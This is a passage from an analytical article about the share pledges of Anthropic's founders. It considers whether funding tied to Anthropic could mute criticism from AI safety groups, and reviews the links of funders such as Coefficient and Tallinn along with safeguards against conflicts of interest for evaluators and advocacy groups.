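The value of the founders' gifts depends on Anthropic's share price. For every 1 percent of the company that a founder owned, a pledge to give away 80 percent was worth about $14 billion at the end of the first day of trading and about $8 billion a week later. Even the lower figure equals roughly seventy years of Coefficient's spending on advanced AI at its recent rate. Insiders usually have to wait several months after a listing before they can sell, so by early December the listing could hardly have changed how much money safety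 groups had.

### Whether Anthropic's wealth will quiet its critics

A safety group funded by Anthropic shares has a reason to hope that Anthropic does well, even if nobody threatens the group. If a harsh report or a strict law lowered the share price, the next grants to the group and its allies might shrink.

J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert found that most of the money patrons gave to the civil rights movement went to moderate, professional groups, which suggests looking first at whom donors choose to fund. If Anthropic's donors made similar choices in AI safety, they would not need to silence anyone, because evaluators and research institutes would grow while groups that want Anthropic closed would stay small.

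So far, indirect ties to Anthropic have not prevented criticism of the company. Coefficient is linked to Anthropic through Moskovitz, an early investor, and Karnofsky, who now works there. Yet Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, published Hashim's attack on Anthropic's draft bill. The Center for AI Safety, which has received millions of dollars from Coefficient, helped organize the statement that Anthropic is not a safe AI company. But both organizations were already established. A new group applying for its first grant has more reason to be careful, and criticism that people decide not to publish leaves no record.

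The funders have some answers to concerns about their financial ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz has moved his Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle, so he does not profit personally from them, although a charity's budget can still depend on the share price. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round and has also been one of MIRI's most important donors, which shows that an investor can support people who want to ban the company's work. Coefficient now has more donors, which should make its grantees less dependent on one fortune, provided the new donors did not make their money at Anthropic.

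Evaluators have the clearest safeguards against conflicts of interest, since METR takes no payment from the labs and Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who hold its shares. Advocacy groups have nothing as strict. Journalists at Transformer disclose their funding, but Open Philanthropy stopped publishing most of its staff's personal ties in 2017. Donors could reduce conflicts by selling their shares early, committing money for several years and letting people with no stake in Anthropic choose the grantees.

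Critics also have other sources of money. The Future of Life Institute relies largely on cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave it in 2021, so it can fund PauseAI without approval from anyone at a lab. But Buterin's gift was worth hundreds of millions of dollars, far less than Anthropic's founders have promised to give away.
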